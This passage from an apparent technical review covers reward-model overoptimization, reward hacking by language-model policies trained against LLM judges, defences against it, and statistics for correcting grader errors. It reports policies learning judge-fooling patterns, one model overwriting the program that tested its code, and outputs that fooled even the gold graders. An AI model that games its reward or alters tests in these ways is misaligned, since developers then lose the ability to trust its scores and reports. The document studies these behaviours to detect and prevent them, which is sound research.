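Researchers had already seen the judge's score and quality diverge when the judge was a reward model trained on preferences. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how the gap grows. Human labels would have been too expensive, so a reward model with six billion parameters provided the gold scores, which were used as the measure of quality. It also labelled pairs of responses, and the judges were smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, trained on those labels.

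The researchers optimized against each judge with best-of-n or reinforcement learning. They measured how far the resulting distribution of answers had moved from the initial policy by d, the square root of the KL divergence. The gain in gold score, R, followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The coefficient α describes the initial gain, and β describes how strongly overoptimization reduces it. Each method has its own fitted values, which also depend on the judge. Larger judges and more training data gave higher gold scores.

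The gain peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/(2β), and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

The amount of optimization needed to reach these distances depends on the method. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which grows very slowly with n. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, quality peaks at about 150 samples, and losing the whole gain would take about 24 million. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, Gao and colleagues found that the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. By their formula, a run that peaks at step 1,000 would return to its starting quality by about step 2,700.

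Their curves also rule out the simplest explanation, that the judge's score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise. With such noise, selecting for a high judge score would still raise the gold score, only more slowly. If the noise and the gold score had equal variance, the gold score would rise by half a point on average for each one-point increase in the judge's score. The gold score fell instead, so either the noise had a different distribution or the judge made errors of another kind.

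Later work extended these results to methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. A quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so the logarithm is not essential. Quality can therefore rise and then fall even without a separate judge for the policy to exploit.

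Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, added the amount of preference data, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean law. In their simplified model, gold rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the possible gain is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Moving further from the initial policy helps only until the allowed KL divergence reaches the logarithm of the amount of data, after which the data can't support any further gain. If all responses are relevant to a given prompt, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit on the gain by only about 10%.

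In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the peak gold score grew as this formula predicts and much more slowly than the square root of M. For the smallest judge, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. Aouad and colleagues tested only best-of-n and a reweighting of answers the initial model had already written. They did not train a policy, so their result does not cover behaviours that become common only through training.

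All these curves show the combined effect of a judge's errors on the average score. They can help in deciding how far to optimize, but they don't show which error a policy will exploit.

### Predicting which error training will find

Some language-model judges accept answers that have no content, and Gupta and Joshi describe training runs that converged on such answers. Whether this happens depends partly on chance. With one judge they describe, five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, even though the runs differed only in their random seed.

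In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict before training which of the judge's errors the policy would exploit first. Their exposure score multiplies how often the starting policy produces a pattern by how often the judge wrongly accepts it. If the policy writes 256 answers per step, a pattern that appears in 4% of them and passes 60% of the time earns about six rewards per step. A pattern that appears in only 0.3% of answers but passes 95% of the time earns less than one. The policy should therefore exploit the first pattern first, even though the judge is worse at rejecting the second.

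The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with seven different judges. The untuned model almost never produced the patterns they were studying (19 cases in 174,760 answers), so they first fine-tuned it on examples that contained 14 known patterns in varying amounts. They counted a pattern as exploited when the share of answers that showed it and were wrong but accepted rose by at least five percentage points in two evaluations in a row.

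The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the pattern with the highest exposure was exploited first, whereas the pattern with the highest false positive rate came first in only 6 and the pattern the policy wrote most often in only 2. No pattern that started below about two rewarded answers per step was exploited within 300 steps. Doubling the exposure roughly halved the time until exploitation began. In six more runs with only two patterns each, Lyu and colleagues correctly predicted which pattern would be exploited first and roughly when.

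Testing a judge on ordinary answers can miss weaknesses that matter when choosing one for training. In one comparison, two judges were used to train the same starting policies on hard problems. The policies learned to exploit the judge with 97.9% accuracy on ordinary answers in all three runs, but exploited the judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one of three. The less accurate judge accepted the exploited patterns less often.

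All the exploitation happened on hard problems. Early in training, the judges that proved vulnerable accepted about a fifth of the answers to these problems, so an accepted exploit had a large advantage. On easy problems they accepted about two thirds, which cut the advantage by more than half. Training reinforces a pattern on average only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other answers, which is harder when most answers are right. The easy problems also came from different sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

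Exposure predicts only the first exploited pattern. In several runs, a second pattern that the judge accepted more often later replaced the first. Once the first pattern makes up most of each group, only a pattern that the judge accepts more often can still score above average.

The method also requires a list of patterns to check. Lyu and colleagues used known patterns and deliberately made them common in a single small model. Three control runs without that preparation showed no exploitation in 300 steps. Their score can rank known risks but can't rule out unknown ones. It also doesn't predict how much accuracy will fall, which in the arithmetic experiments depended on the conditional advantage.

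### Remedies during training

Gupta and Joshi surveyed 58 studies and found that only seven tested a defence against exploitable errors during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models.

**Periodic gold checks.** Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty judge with gold labels on some of the steps. With gold labels on every tenth step, the runs that had plateaued were only delayed. The collapse with "python" still happened, but more slowly, and preventing it took gold labels on every second step. In a run of 500 steps with 256 answers each, the first schedule uses 12,800 gold labels and the second uses 64,000. Gold labels for arithmetic cost almost nothing, but expert labels would be expensive.

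In most cases the policy kept writing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty judge then accepted every output, so nearly all of the useful training signal came from the gold steps. A developer who later removed the gold checks would still have a policy that writes the trigger. This test used only small models on the same arithmetic task.

Another option is to retrain the judge to reject the answers that fool it. The experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe used patterns found by a separate search, although the policy's own false positives would be the natural training data. Over ten runs, retraining cut the average number of false positives during GRPO from 655 to 42. The median fell from 168 to 40, so a few very bad runs account for much of the change in the average. Retraining also prevented all eight collapses seen across two datasets.

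The protection was incomplete. A new search found other patterns that the retrained judges accepted between 8.75% and 31% of the time. The experiment covered one pairing of policy and judge. It's unclear how often a developer would have to repeat the process as the policy changes.

Blocking a single pattern with a fixed rule does even less. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the pattern that had dominated an earlier run, another took its place, and exploitation began only 10 or 20 steps later.

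Judges that give a verdict without writing out their reasoning have been less prone to exploitation in two studies. Huang and colleagues found that training exploited a generative judge but not a discriminative one. Lyu and colleagues saw no exploitation in any run with xVerify, a specialized judge that accepted each of the tested patterns on at most 0.4% of problems. Both studies, however, were limited to mathematics with reference answers.

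A KL penalty for moving away from the untuned model should slow the spread of a rare exploit. At the theoretical optimum, training with the penalty multiplies the probabilities of equally rewarded answers by the same factor. If the judge rewards right answers and the exploit equally, and right answers are ten times as common before training, they remain ten times as common afterwards. The penalty therefore gives little protection on problems where the exploit starts out more common than the right answer.

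In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the KL penalty acted like stopping training earlier. It did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the initial policy, and it widened the gap between the judge's score and the gold score. They tested it with only one size of policy and one size of judge, and warn that the result may depend on the training settings. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) used a KL penalty throughout, and their model, Qwen3-4B, still learned to exploit the reward.

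The developer can use early stopping, measuring accuracy on gold labels at regular intervals and keeping the best checkpoint. In the 4B-judge run, that checkpoint would have been about five points more accurate than the last one. But early stopping can't make up for what the policy failed to learn before the peak, and it helps little when accuracy plateaus rather than falls.

The measurements must also be precise enough to show a decline. At 70% accuracy, a check on 200 answers has a standard error of about three points, so a real drop of five points could easily go unnoticed. The final test needs separate gold labels, because the best of many noisy measurements is partly due to luck.

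**Monitors and easier problems.** A monitor is a second automated check that looks for reward hacking so that training can penalize it. Wong and colleagues ran each setting ten times on a coding task and found that simulated monitors with random errors matched or outperformed real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. A monitor's accuracy before training is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will work, as is a judge's. Adding easier problems reduced reward hacking with or without a monitor, consistent with Lyu and colleagues' findings.

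Developers can also use the policy's internal activations to discourage shortcuts. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which the small model Phi-4-mini could overwrite the program that tested its code, and did so in 99.9% of its answers. Reducing the advantage of answers whose activations resembled those of a shortcut lowered this share to 24.9%. The share of problems solved rose from 1.2% to 12.0%, so the policy recovered some ability.

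Gold checks and early stopping both fail if the policy can also fool the source of the gold labels. Gupta and Joshi report a case in creative writing where the trained policy's answers fooled both the training judge and the stronger model that supplied the gold verdicts, reaching a win rate of 89.6%. As a result, the training judge, which reasoned before its verdict, appeared to prevent hacking.

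## How is the gain calculated when the grader also makes mistakes?

In that last case, the creative-writing policy's outputs misled the model used to evaluate it, so its win rate mixed real improvement with the grader's errors. To separate the two, a developer needs to define the gain as the tuned model's true accuracy minus the untuned model's on the same prompts, none of which were used to train the model or choose the checkpoint.

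The training judge's score can't be used to measure the gain, even on fresh prompts. Training pushed that score up, and any false positives the policy learned to trigger will also occur on new prompts. In C. Zhang's experiment with leaky unit tests, the training reward rose while held-out accuracy barely changed. A separate grader helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the judge's.

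### Equal and unequal errors

Suppose the untuned model's accuracy and the grader's error rates are the same as in the running example. The table shows what the grader would report for that model and for three tuned ones.

| Model | True accuracy | TPR | FPR | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 40% | 80% | 30% | 50% |
| Tuned, better, same grader errors | 50% | 80% | 30% | 55% |
| Tuned, no better, more false positives | 40% | 80% | 50% | 62% |
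| Tuned, worse, more false positives | 30% | 80% | 50% | 59% |

If the grader has the same error rates on both models, the measured gain is the true gain multiplied by the grader's J. Here J is 0.50, so a true gain of 10 points is measured as 5. If the tuned model has only learned to write more convincing wrong answers, the measured gain is 12 points even though the true gain is zero. In the last row, the measured gain is 9 points for a model that got 10 points worse.

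Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, writes the two effects as one equation, a classical result on misclassification:

$$\text{graded gain} = J_{\text{base}}\cdot\text{true gain} + \Delta\text{TPR}\cdot a_{\text{tuned}} + \Delta\text{FPR}\cdot(1-a_{\text{tuned}})$$

Here a is true accuracy, and Δ is the grader's rate on the tuned model's answers minus its rate on the untuned model's. Small gains are the most vulnerable to changes in the grader's error rates. When J is 0.50, a true gain of 2 points adds 1 point to the graded gain, and so does a rise in the FPR from 30% to about 32%.

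Li measured how often this matters, using public results from 35 versions of mini-SWE-agent, a simple program that lets language models repair software. Three language models graded the repairs on 250 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and test results served as the gold labels. Li compared 20 pairs of successive versions using each grader, for a total of 60 comparisons. In 32 of them, the part of the difference due to unequal errors was distinguishable from zero. In eight, the grader's interval showed an improvement that the tests couldn't confirm, even though the graders ranked the 35 versions in roughly the same order as the tests did.

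The graders also accepted more failed repairs from the more capable agents, even on the same tasks. A follow-up with eight configurations of another agent found the same pattern, but it used the same 250 tasks. These agents were presumably not trained on the graders' scores, so the graders' errors can differ between agents without reward hacking. Li treats the test results as true, but they are also imperfect, and a human review of the repairs is still pending.

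With gold labels, a developer can check directly whether the grader's error rates differ between the two models. Any difference in how often the grader accepts the two models' answers is a difference in FPR on problems that both got wrong, and a difference in TPR on problems that both got right.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that a grader that agrees with the gold labels 95% of the time can still overestimate or underestimate a model's accuracy by 5 points. If it overestimates one model's accuracy and underestimates another's by that much, the measured difference between them is off by 10 points. Without further assumptions, the grader would need more than 99% agreement on each model to guarantee the right order for two models that differ by 2 points.

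### Correcting the score with measured error rates

The share of answers that the grader accepts is q = FPR + J·a. Solving for a gives the corrected accuracy:

$$\hat a = \frac{q-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

In the first comparison in the table, this formula turns 50% and 55% back into 40% and 50%. Epidemiologists have used it since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model graders and derives a confidence interval for the result.

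The developer has to estimate both rates from gold-labelled answers, and their uncertainty carries over into the corrected accuracy. If N is the number of graded answers, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of right and wrong answers in the gold-labelled set, the variance is approximately

$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{q(1-q)}{N}+\frac{a^2\,\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{m_1}+\frac{(1-a)^2\,\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{m_0}\right]$$

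The first term shrinks as the developer grades more answers, but the other two shrink only with more gold labels. Dividing by J² enlarges all three terms, by a factor of four in this example.

Suppose the developer uses the grader to score 1,000 answers from each model and has gold labels for a separate random sample of 200 from each. If the true accuracies are 40% and 50%, the corrected gain is about 10 points, with a 95% interval from −9 to +29, treating the two estimates as independent. Even with unlimited graded answers, the margin would be about 17 points on each side. Comparing only the two sets of 200 gold labels, without the grader, would give an interval from about 0 to +20.

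The correction does worse here because it uses the gold labels only to estimate the grader's error rates, not to count how many of the 200 answers were right. Lee and colleagues calculate when the grader is still worth using. With equal false positive and false negative rates and unlimited graded answers, J has to exceed about 0.71, and at that threshold the grader helps only when the model being graded is right about half the time. They tested seven language models as graders on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous responses. None met the condition there, but GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

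One advantage of the correction is that it remains valid even if the gold-labelled set has a different share of right answers from the test set, as long as the grader's two error rates are the same on both. A developer could therefore measure the rates once, on the untuned model's answers, and reuse them for the tuned model, but only if tuning doesn't change them.

Correcting the tuned model's score with the grader's error rates on the untuned model's answers can be worse than not correcting it. In the third row of the table, the grader accepts 62% of the tuned model's answers. With the untuned model's rates, the formula gives an accuracy of (0.62 − 0.30)/0.50 = 64%, which raises the false gain from 12 points to 24. With the rates measured on the tuned model's own answers, it gives (0.62 − 0.50)/0.30 = 40%, which is correct.

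Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found an extreme case with biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The grader, Mistral Large, was given the reasoning of two models without their final answers and judged whether it led to the right one. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the grader marked 99% of Qwen's right answers as correct and only 75% of Gemma's.

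| Method | Gemma minus Qwen, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | – |
| Raw grader scores | −12.7 | −17 to −8 |
| Corrected with Qwen's rates | −33.0 | −49 to −19 |
| Corrected with each model's own rates | −0.2 | −64 to +53 |
| Prediction-powered inference | +14.9 | +6 to +24 |

The correction with shared rates gave a confident estimate in the wrong direction. Using separate rates removed the false confidence, but the interval was too wide to be useful because the grader's J on Gemma's answers was only 0.09. Prediction-powered inference, which combines gold labels with grader scores in a different way, was the only method to get the direction right, but its interval missed the true value.

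A tuned model may resemble its starting checkpoint more closely than Gemma resembles Qwen, which comes from a different company. But Li found a similar problem between successive versions of one agent, where reusing the old version's rates raised the error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Some of that increase is amplified sampling noise, which would occur even if the two versions' rates were equal. In about a quarter of Li's resamples, at least one old version's estimated J was zero or negative, so the correction failed.

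Fiedler recommends publishing TPR, FPR and J for each model, with intervals for each and for the difference in J. A difference clearly different from zero rules out shared rates, but an interval that includes zero doesn't justify them, because a small mismatch can still cause an error larger than a small gain. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the difference in J was not clearly different from zero, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

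### Fixed and broken problems

Even a perfect grader leaves uncertainty about whether the gain would hold on other questions. Suppose both models answer the same 200 problems once, with gold labels for all the answers. The tuned model solves 24 problems that the untuned model got wrong, and fails 14 that the untuned model got right. These are the fixed and broken problems. The gain is 10 out of 200, or 5 points, and its standard error is

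$$\frac{\sqrt{24+14-(24-14)^2/200}}{200}\approx 0.031$$

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimated gain, from about −1 to +11 points. McNemar's test is another way to check whether the gain could be due to chance. If training had made no difference overall, each of the 38 changed problems would be equally likely to be fixed or broken, and a split at least as uneven as 24 to 14 would occur about 14% of the time.

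The calculation compares the two models' answers to the same problems. If the untuned model solved 80 of 200 problems and the tuned model solved 90, treating the results as unrelated samples would give a 95% confidence interval for the gain of about −5 to +15 percentage points. Pairing the answers narrows the interval because most problems are easy or hard for both models and so don't affect the difference. Even with pairing, the developer would need about 590 problems for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 5 points, assuming problems changed between solved and unsolved at the same rates.

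Reporting fixed and broken problems separately also shows changes that cancel out in the net gain. A gain of 10 problems could be 12 fixed and 2 broken, with an interval from +1 to +9 percentage points, or 60 fixed and 50 broken, with an interval from −5 to +15. In the second case, training has changed the model's behaviour on more than half the problems, and a user who relied on the model for the 50 broken ones is worse off.

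Some of these changes may be due to sampling alone. At temperature 1, a model with a 50% chance of solving each of 76 problems would appear to fix about 19 and break about 19 between two runs, without any training. To reduce this noise, the developer can sample several answers per problem and average their scores for each model. The developer then takes the difference between the models on each problem and calculates the interval from those differences.

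An imperfect grader makes the counts much harder to interpret. Suppose two models solve the same 80 of 200 problems, and the grader has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 30%. If its errors on the two models' answers are independent, it will report about 38 problems as fixed and 38 as broken, although none changed. These false changes make the real ones hard to detect. In the example with 24 fixed and 14 broken, the graded gain would be 2.5 points on average, with a margin of about ±9 points. According to a formula from Li, the test on 200 graded problems would have about the same power as one on 22 gold-labelled problems.

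The graded gain can even have the wrong sign when the grader treats both models alike on every problem. Its size depends on how well the grader separates right from wrong on the problems that changed:

$$\text{graded gain}=\frac{N_{\text{fixed}}\,J_{\text{fixed}}-N_{\text{broken}}\,J_{\text{broken}}}{N}$$

If J averages 0.3 on the 24 fixed problems and 0.6 on the 14 broken ones, the result is −0.6 points instead of +5. This could happen if training mostly helped on hard problems, where graders tend to be less reliable.

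### Combining a few gold labels with many grader scores

Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method from 2023, uses the gold labels to measure the grader's error in the gain itself. For each prompt, the grader's difference is its verdict on the tuned model's answer minus its verdict on the untuned model's, so it is 1, 0 or −1. The gold difference is the same calculation with gold labels. The estimated gain is

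$$\text{mean grader difference on the unlabelled prompts} + \text{mean (gold} - \text{grader) difference on the labelled prompts}$$

Suppose the grader's scores show a gain of 12 points on 2,000 prompts. On another 200 prompts, drawn at random from the same source, its scores show a gain of 11 points, but the gold labels show a gain of only 1. The grader therefore overstates the gain by 10 points on the labelled prompts. Subtracting this from 12 gives an estimated gain of 2 points.

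The correction works even if the grader errs differently on the two models, and the developer doesn't need to know why. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives a constructed example in which a grader that favours long texts measures no benefit from a plainer writing style. The grader stays biased, but the labelled sample shows by how much. The method does need good-quality gold labels for a random sample of answers. If people label only the answers that look suspicious, the correction reflects those answers and not the whole set. Most versions also assume that the sampling plan doesn't change in response to earlier results, although *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) lists recent extensions that allow it.

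With a weak grader, the plain version can give a less precise estimate than the gold labels alone. In the example with 24 fixed and 14 broken problems, giving the grader full weight, as the plain version does, would more than double the variance. A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the grader's contribution by a weight chosen to minimise the variance. In this example, that weight would be about 0.22 with plenty of graded prompts. At the ideal weight, the estimate is never less precise than one from the gold labels alone.

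How much the grader can save depends on the correlation ρ between its scores and the gold labels. With unlimited graded prompts and the ideal weight, n gold labels give the same precision as

$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels without a grader. For the running grader and the untuned model's accuracy, ρ² is 0.24, so 100 gold labels do the work of about 132.

Dorner and colleagues prove that a grader no more accurate than the model it grades can reduce the number of gold labels needed by at most a factor of two. Suppose a model is right on 900 of 1,000 answers, and the grader also makes 100 mistakes. In the most favourable case, the grader rejects all 100 wrong answers and 100 right ones, so only half of its rejections are correct. ρ² is then 0.44, and 100 gold labels give as precise an estimate as 180 would without the grader.

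The theorem holds when gold labels and grader scores are both binary, the gold-labelled prompts are independent random draws, and the estimate is unbiased. A slightly weaker version covers graders that score on a scale. The theorem limits the number of gold labels saved, not the total cost of the evaluation. It doesn't apply when a stronger model grades a weaker one. In tests on two benchmarks, Dorner and colleagues rarely saw savings above a factor of two, and only when a leading model graded a much weaker one. A small model under training may well have a much stronger grader, so the limit matters most to developers working with the best models available.

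High agreement doesn't guarantee that a grader will usefully reduce the number of gold labels needed either. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people's preferences between two responses 68% of the time, but the correlation was only 0.18. At that correlation, 100 gold labels combined with the grader's judgments would give an estimate about as precise as 103 gold labels alone.

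For a gain, the saving is usually smaller than for a single model's accuracy. Li shows that if the two models have equal variances and the grader errs at the same rates on both, the extra labels gained shrink by the factor

$$\frac{1-r}{1-r_{\text{error}}}$$

where r is the correlation between the two models' results across problems, and r_error is the correlation between the grader's errors on them. A tuned model and its starting checkpoint mostly solve the same problems, so r is high. In the 200-problem example it is about 0.6. If the grader's errors on the two answers are unrelated, 100 labelled pairs then do the work of only about 112, and the interval is 6% narrower. Li's measured saving was similar, at 5% of the interval's width with 80 labelled tasks. The grader helps more if it tends to make the same mistake on both models' answers, because that mistake cancels in the difference.

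Gold labels for a few hundred pairs are therefore hard to replace. If an answer key or a thorough test suite can easily provide them, the developer should label the whole test set that way rather than use a language-model grader.

### Clustered questions, training seeds and checkpoints

The formula for paired problems assumes that the problems are independent. Many test sets contain groups of related questions, such as several about one passage or variants of one template, and a model that has learned to handle one of them often handles the rest. Suppose the 200 problems are 40 templates with five variants each, and the differences within a template have a correlation of 0.3. The variance is then 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 times as large, and the interval for the 5-point gain widens from [−1, +11] to about [−4, +14]. The usual remedy is to resample whole templates instead of single questions. Repeated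 attempts at one problem should be grouped in the same way. In one part of Li's study, each agent attempted each task four times, and the main test treated the task as the unit.

An interval based on questions describes one particular checkpoint. It can support the claim that this checkpoint is better than the untuned model, but not the claim that training with this judge improves the model, because another run with a different random seed might turn out differently. That broader claim needs several runs. With R runs and Q questions, the variance of the average gain is roughly

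$$\frac{V_{\text{run}}}{R}+\frac{V_{\text{question}}}{Q}+\frac{V_{\text{both}}}{RQ}$$

where the last term covers questions on which the runs happen to differ. More runs do nothing for the middle term. If the test set happens to suit the method, all the runs benefit.

Suppose five runs gain 2, 4, 5, 5 and 9 points. The average gain is 5 points, and its 95% confidence interval, based on the variation between runs, is about 2 to 8 points. A developer who did only one run could have reported anything from 2 to 9. The share of the gold gain recovered is even less certain, because it combines the errors in the judge run, the gold run and the untuned score.

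An improvement over the untuned model can be obvious even when the differences between training methods are not. In *DataFlex-RL*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and checked rewards, using the same 12 seeds for each of 13 ways of choosing or weighting the training data. Ordinary GRPO raised average accuracy on 12 benchmarks by 7.76 points over the untuned model. Eight methods that selected or reweighted answers had average results within about one point of each other, and none was distinguishable from ordinary GRPO. Comparisons between two judges will often involve differences that small.

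The choice of benchmarks can also decide which method seems best. Liang and colleagues ranked nine runs of another Qwen model by their average score on six mostly mathematical benchmarks, and again by their average on all 12. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.33. A developer who chose the benchmarks after seeing the results could therefore choose which method ranked first.

Choosing the best of several checkpoints also inflates the measured gain. Suppose ten checkpoints from one run are equally good, and each measured gain has an independent error of 3 points. The best measured gain will exceed the true one by about 4.6 points on average. Checkpoints that answer the same questions share part of their error, but even if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the excess is about 3.3 points. The untuned model is scored only once, so the comparison favours the tuned model even if training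 achieved nothing.

To avoid this, the developer can fix the number of training steps in advance, or choose the checkpoint on validation prompts and then test only that checkpoint on new prompts. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) also treats validating a gain and accepting a checkpoint as separate tasks. If the developer tries another checkpoint after seeing the test result, the test prompts have become validation prompts, and the next claim needs new test prompts.

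## How can a gain be shown on tasks without an answer key?

Correcting a grader's scores requires gold labels, but essays, medical advice and business plans have no answer key to supply them. The lack of an answer key is usually why developers train with a language-model judge on such tasks. It also makes the judge's mistakes hard to see, because scores can rise whether the responses have improved or the policy has just learned to produce whatever the judge scores highly.

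### Wrong verdicts and missing criteria

Developers often give the judge a rubric, but the score can still be wrong, either because the judge misapplies the rubric or because the rubric leaves something out. Suppose a user asks about a headache that has lasted a week, and the rubric has two criteria: the response names at least three possible causes, and it says when to see a doctor. One response names only two causes, but the judge credits it with three. A more careful judge would correct that mistake. Another response meets both criteria but names twelve causes, two of them invented, over three pages. A shorter, accurate response would serve the user better, but even a perfect judge would give this one full marks because the rubric has no criterion against false claims or padding.

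A developer can check for wrong verdicts by having a stronger grader apply the same rubric to the same responses. This check can't reveal criteria missing from the rubric. To find those, graders have to compare the responses without the rubric.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) did both in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO in separate runs on 12,519 medical prompts and 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of stronger models on 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the scientific ones. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% in both fields. The panel, made up of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, took no part in training.

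### Credit for criteria that the response did not meet

Every 25 training steps, the researchers picked out the criteria that the judge credited at that checkpoint but had not credited at the one before. They then calculated how many of these new credits the whole panel rejected:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of new credits that all three panel members reject}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}$$

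Under the weak judge, this rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The rate also rose by about 25 points for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters when they were trained on the medical prompts with the weak judge, so the problem was not limited to small policies.

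The 65% rate covers only new credits, so it does not mean that the model had become worse than the untuned one. Late in training, the policy meets few criteria for the first time, so chance changes in the judge's verdicts probably make up more of the new credits. The medical policy's rubric score, as judged by the panel, rose from 0.25 before training to 0.38 at step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. On HealthBench, a separate medical test with physician-written rubrics, its score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277. The weak judge's own score peaked at or near the end of the run, so it did not reveal the decline.

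Mahmoud and colleagues classified 53,447 cases where the judge wrongly gave credit. In 36% of them, the response met only part of a criterion that required several things. In 35%, the judge credited something the response only implied, and in 29%, it accepted the general topic or a related idea instead of the exact claim. The strong judge made about a seventh as many errors, in nearly the same proportions.

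They also propose a warning sign that needs no panel. The developer puts the rubric into the policy's prompt, samples responses, and measures how much less probability the policy assigns to the same responses when the rubric is absent. This gap narrows as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In all four main runs, the gap was narrowest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. But the measure tracks how closely the policy follows the rubric, so it can't detect omissions in the rubric.

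### A better rubric score for a worse response

The strong judge removed most of the wrong verdicts, but the gaps in the rubric remained. In the medical run with the strong judge, a panel of three models preferred the tuned model's response on 85.8% of prompts when they applied the rubric. Without the rubric, the same three models preferred the untuned model's response on 78.4%. The run in which the share of wrong new credits reached 65% used a weaker judge.

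The graders without the rubric also rated each response from 1 to 7:

| Average rating | Untuned model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics may explain the decline, because about 90% of their weight rewarded a response for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% penalized errors or unwanted content. During training, the average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and the number of incorrect claims rose with it. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this as a correlation and do not claim to have shown that the imbalance caused the decline.

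However, the instructions for the graders without the rubric favoured the untuned model. They listed conciseness among five qualities to rate and required a long list with several errors to score below a shorter, fully accurate response. This is sensible for medical advice, but other instructions might have produced a smaller margin. The margin was smaller on HealthBench prompts, where the graders preferred the untuned model in 407 of 718 comparisons, or 57%. Each run also used only one training seed.

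Even so, the tuned models also did worse in the other runs. With GPT-5.4 as the only grader, the medical policy's overall rating fell by 2.26 points when trained with the weak judge and by 0.95 when trained with the strong one. The closest result came from the science run with the strong judge, where the tuned model won only 37.6% of comparisons with the untuned base model.

Later methods try to repair the rubric or make it harder to exploit. *RubricArmor* (2026) fixes defects in rubrics before training starts. It also describes a method that leaves out some criteria at random at each step, so that the policy never trains on the same rubric twice.

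### When the stronger grader makes the same mistake

A panel of stronger graders is useful only if the policy's tricks don't work on it. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the tricks did work. The researchers used gpt-oss-120b as the gold model to score responses from 0 to 9, then trained smaller Qwen3 models as judges to imitate those scores. One group of judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, gave a score directly. A second group, with 1.7 to 8 billion, reasoned before scoring and had also learned from the gold model's written reasoning.

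The researchers used these judges to train three small policies, based on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. The gold model graded the checkpoints on 1,000 held-out prompts. Most policies trained with judges that scored directly eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while their gold scores rose and then fell. A larger judge raised the peak and delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. A KL penalty didn't prevent it either, at any of the four strengths tested.

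The gold score also kept rising with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. A judge's agreement with the gold model on a fixed test set did not predict this difference. In the table, 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance-level agreement.

| Judge | Agreement with gold model | Policies' gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, scores directly | 87.8 | Rises, then falls |
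| 14B, scores directly with the gold model's rubrics | 89.7 | Rises, then falls |
| 8B, reasons, never saw the gold model's reasoning | 86.0 | Rises, then falls |
| 4B, reasons, learned from the gold model's reasoning | 85.9 | Keeps rising |
| 8B, reasons, learned from the gold model's reasoning | 89.3 | Keeps rising |

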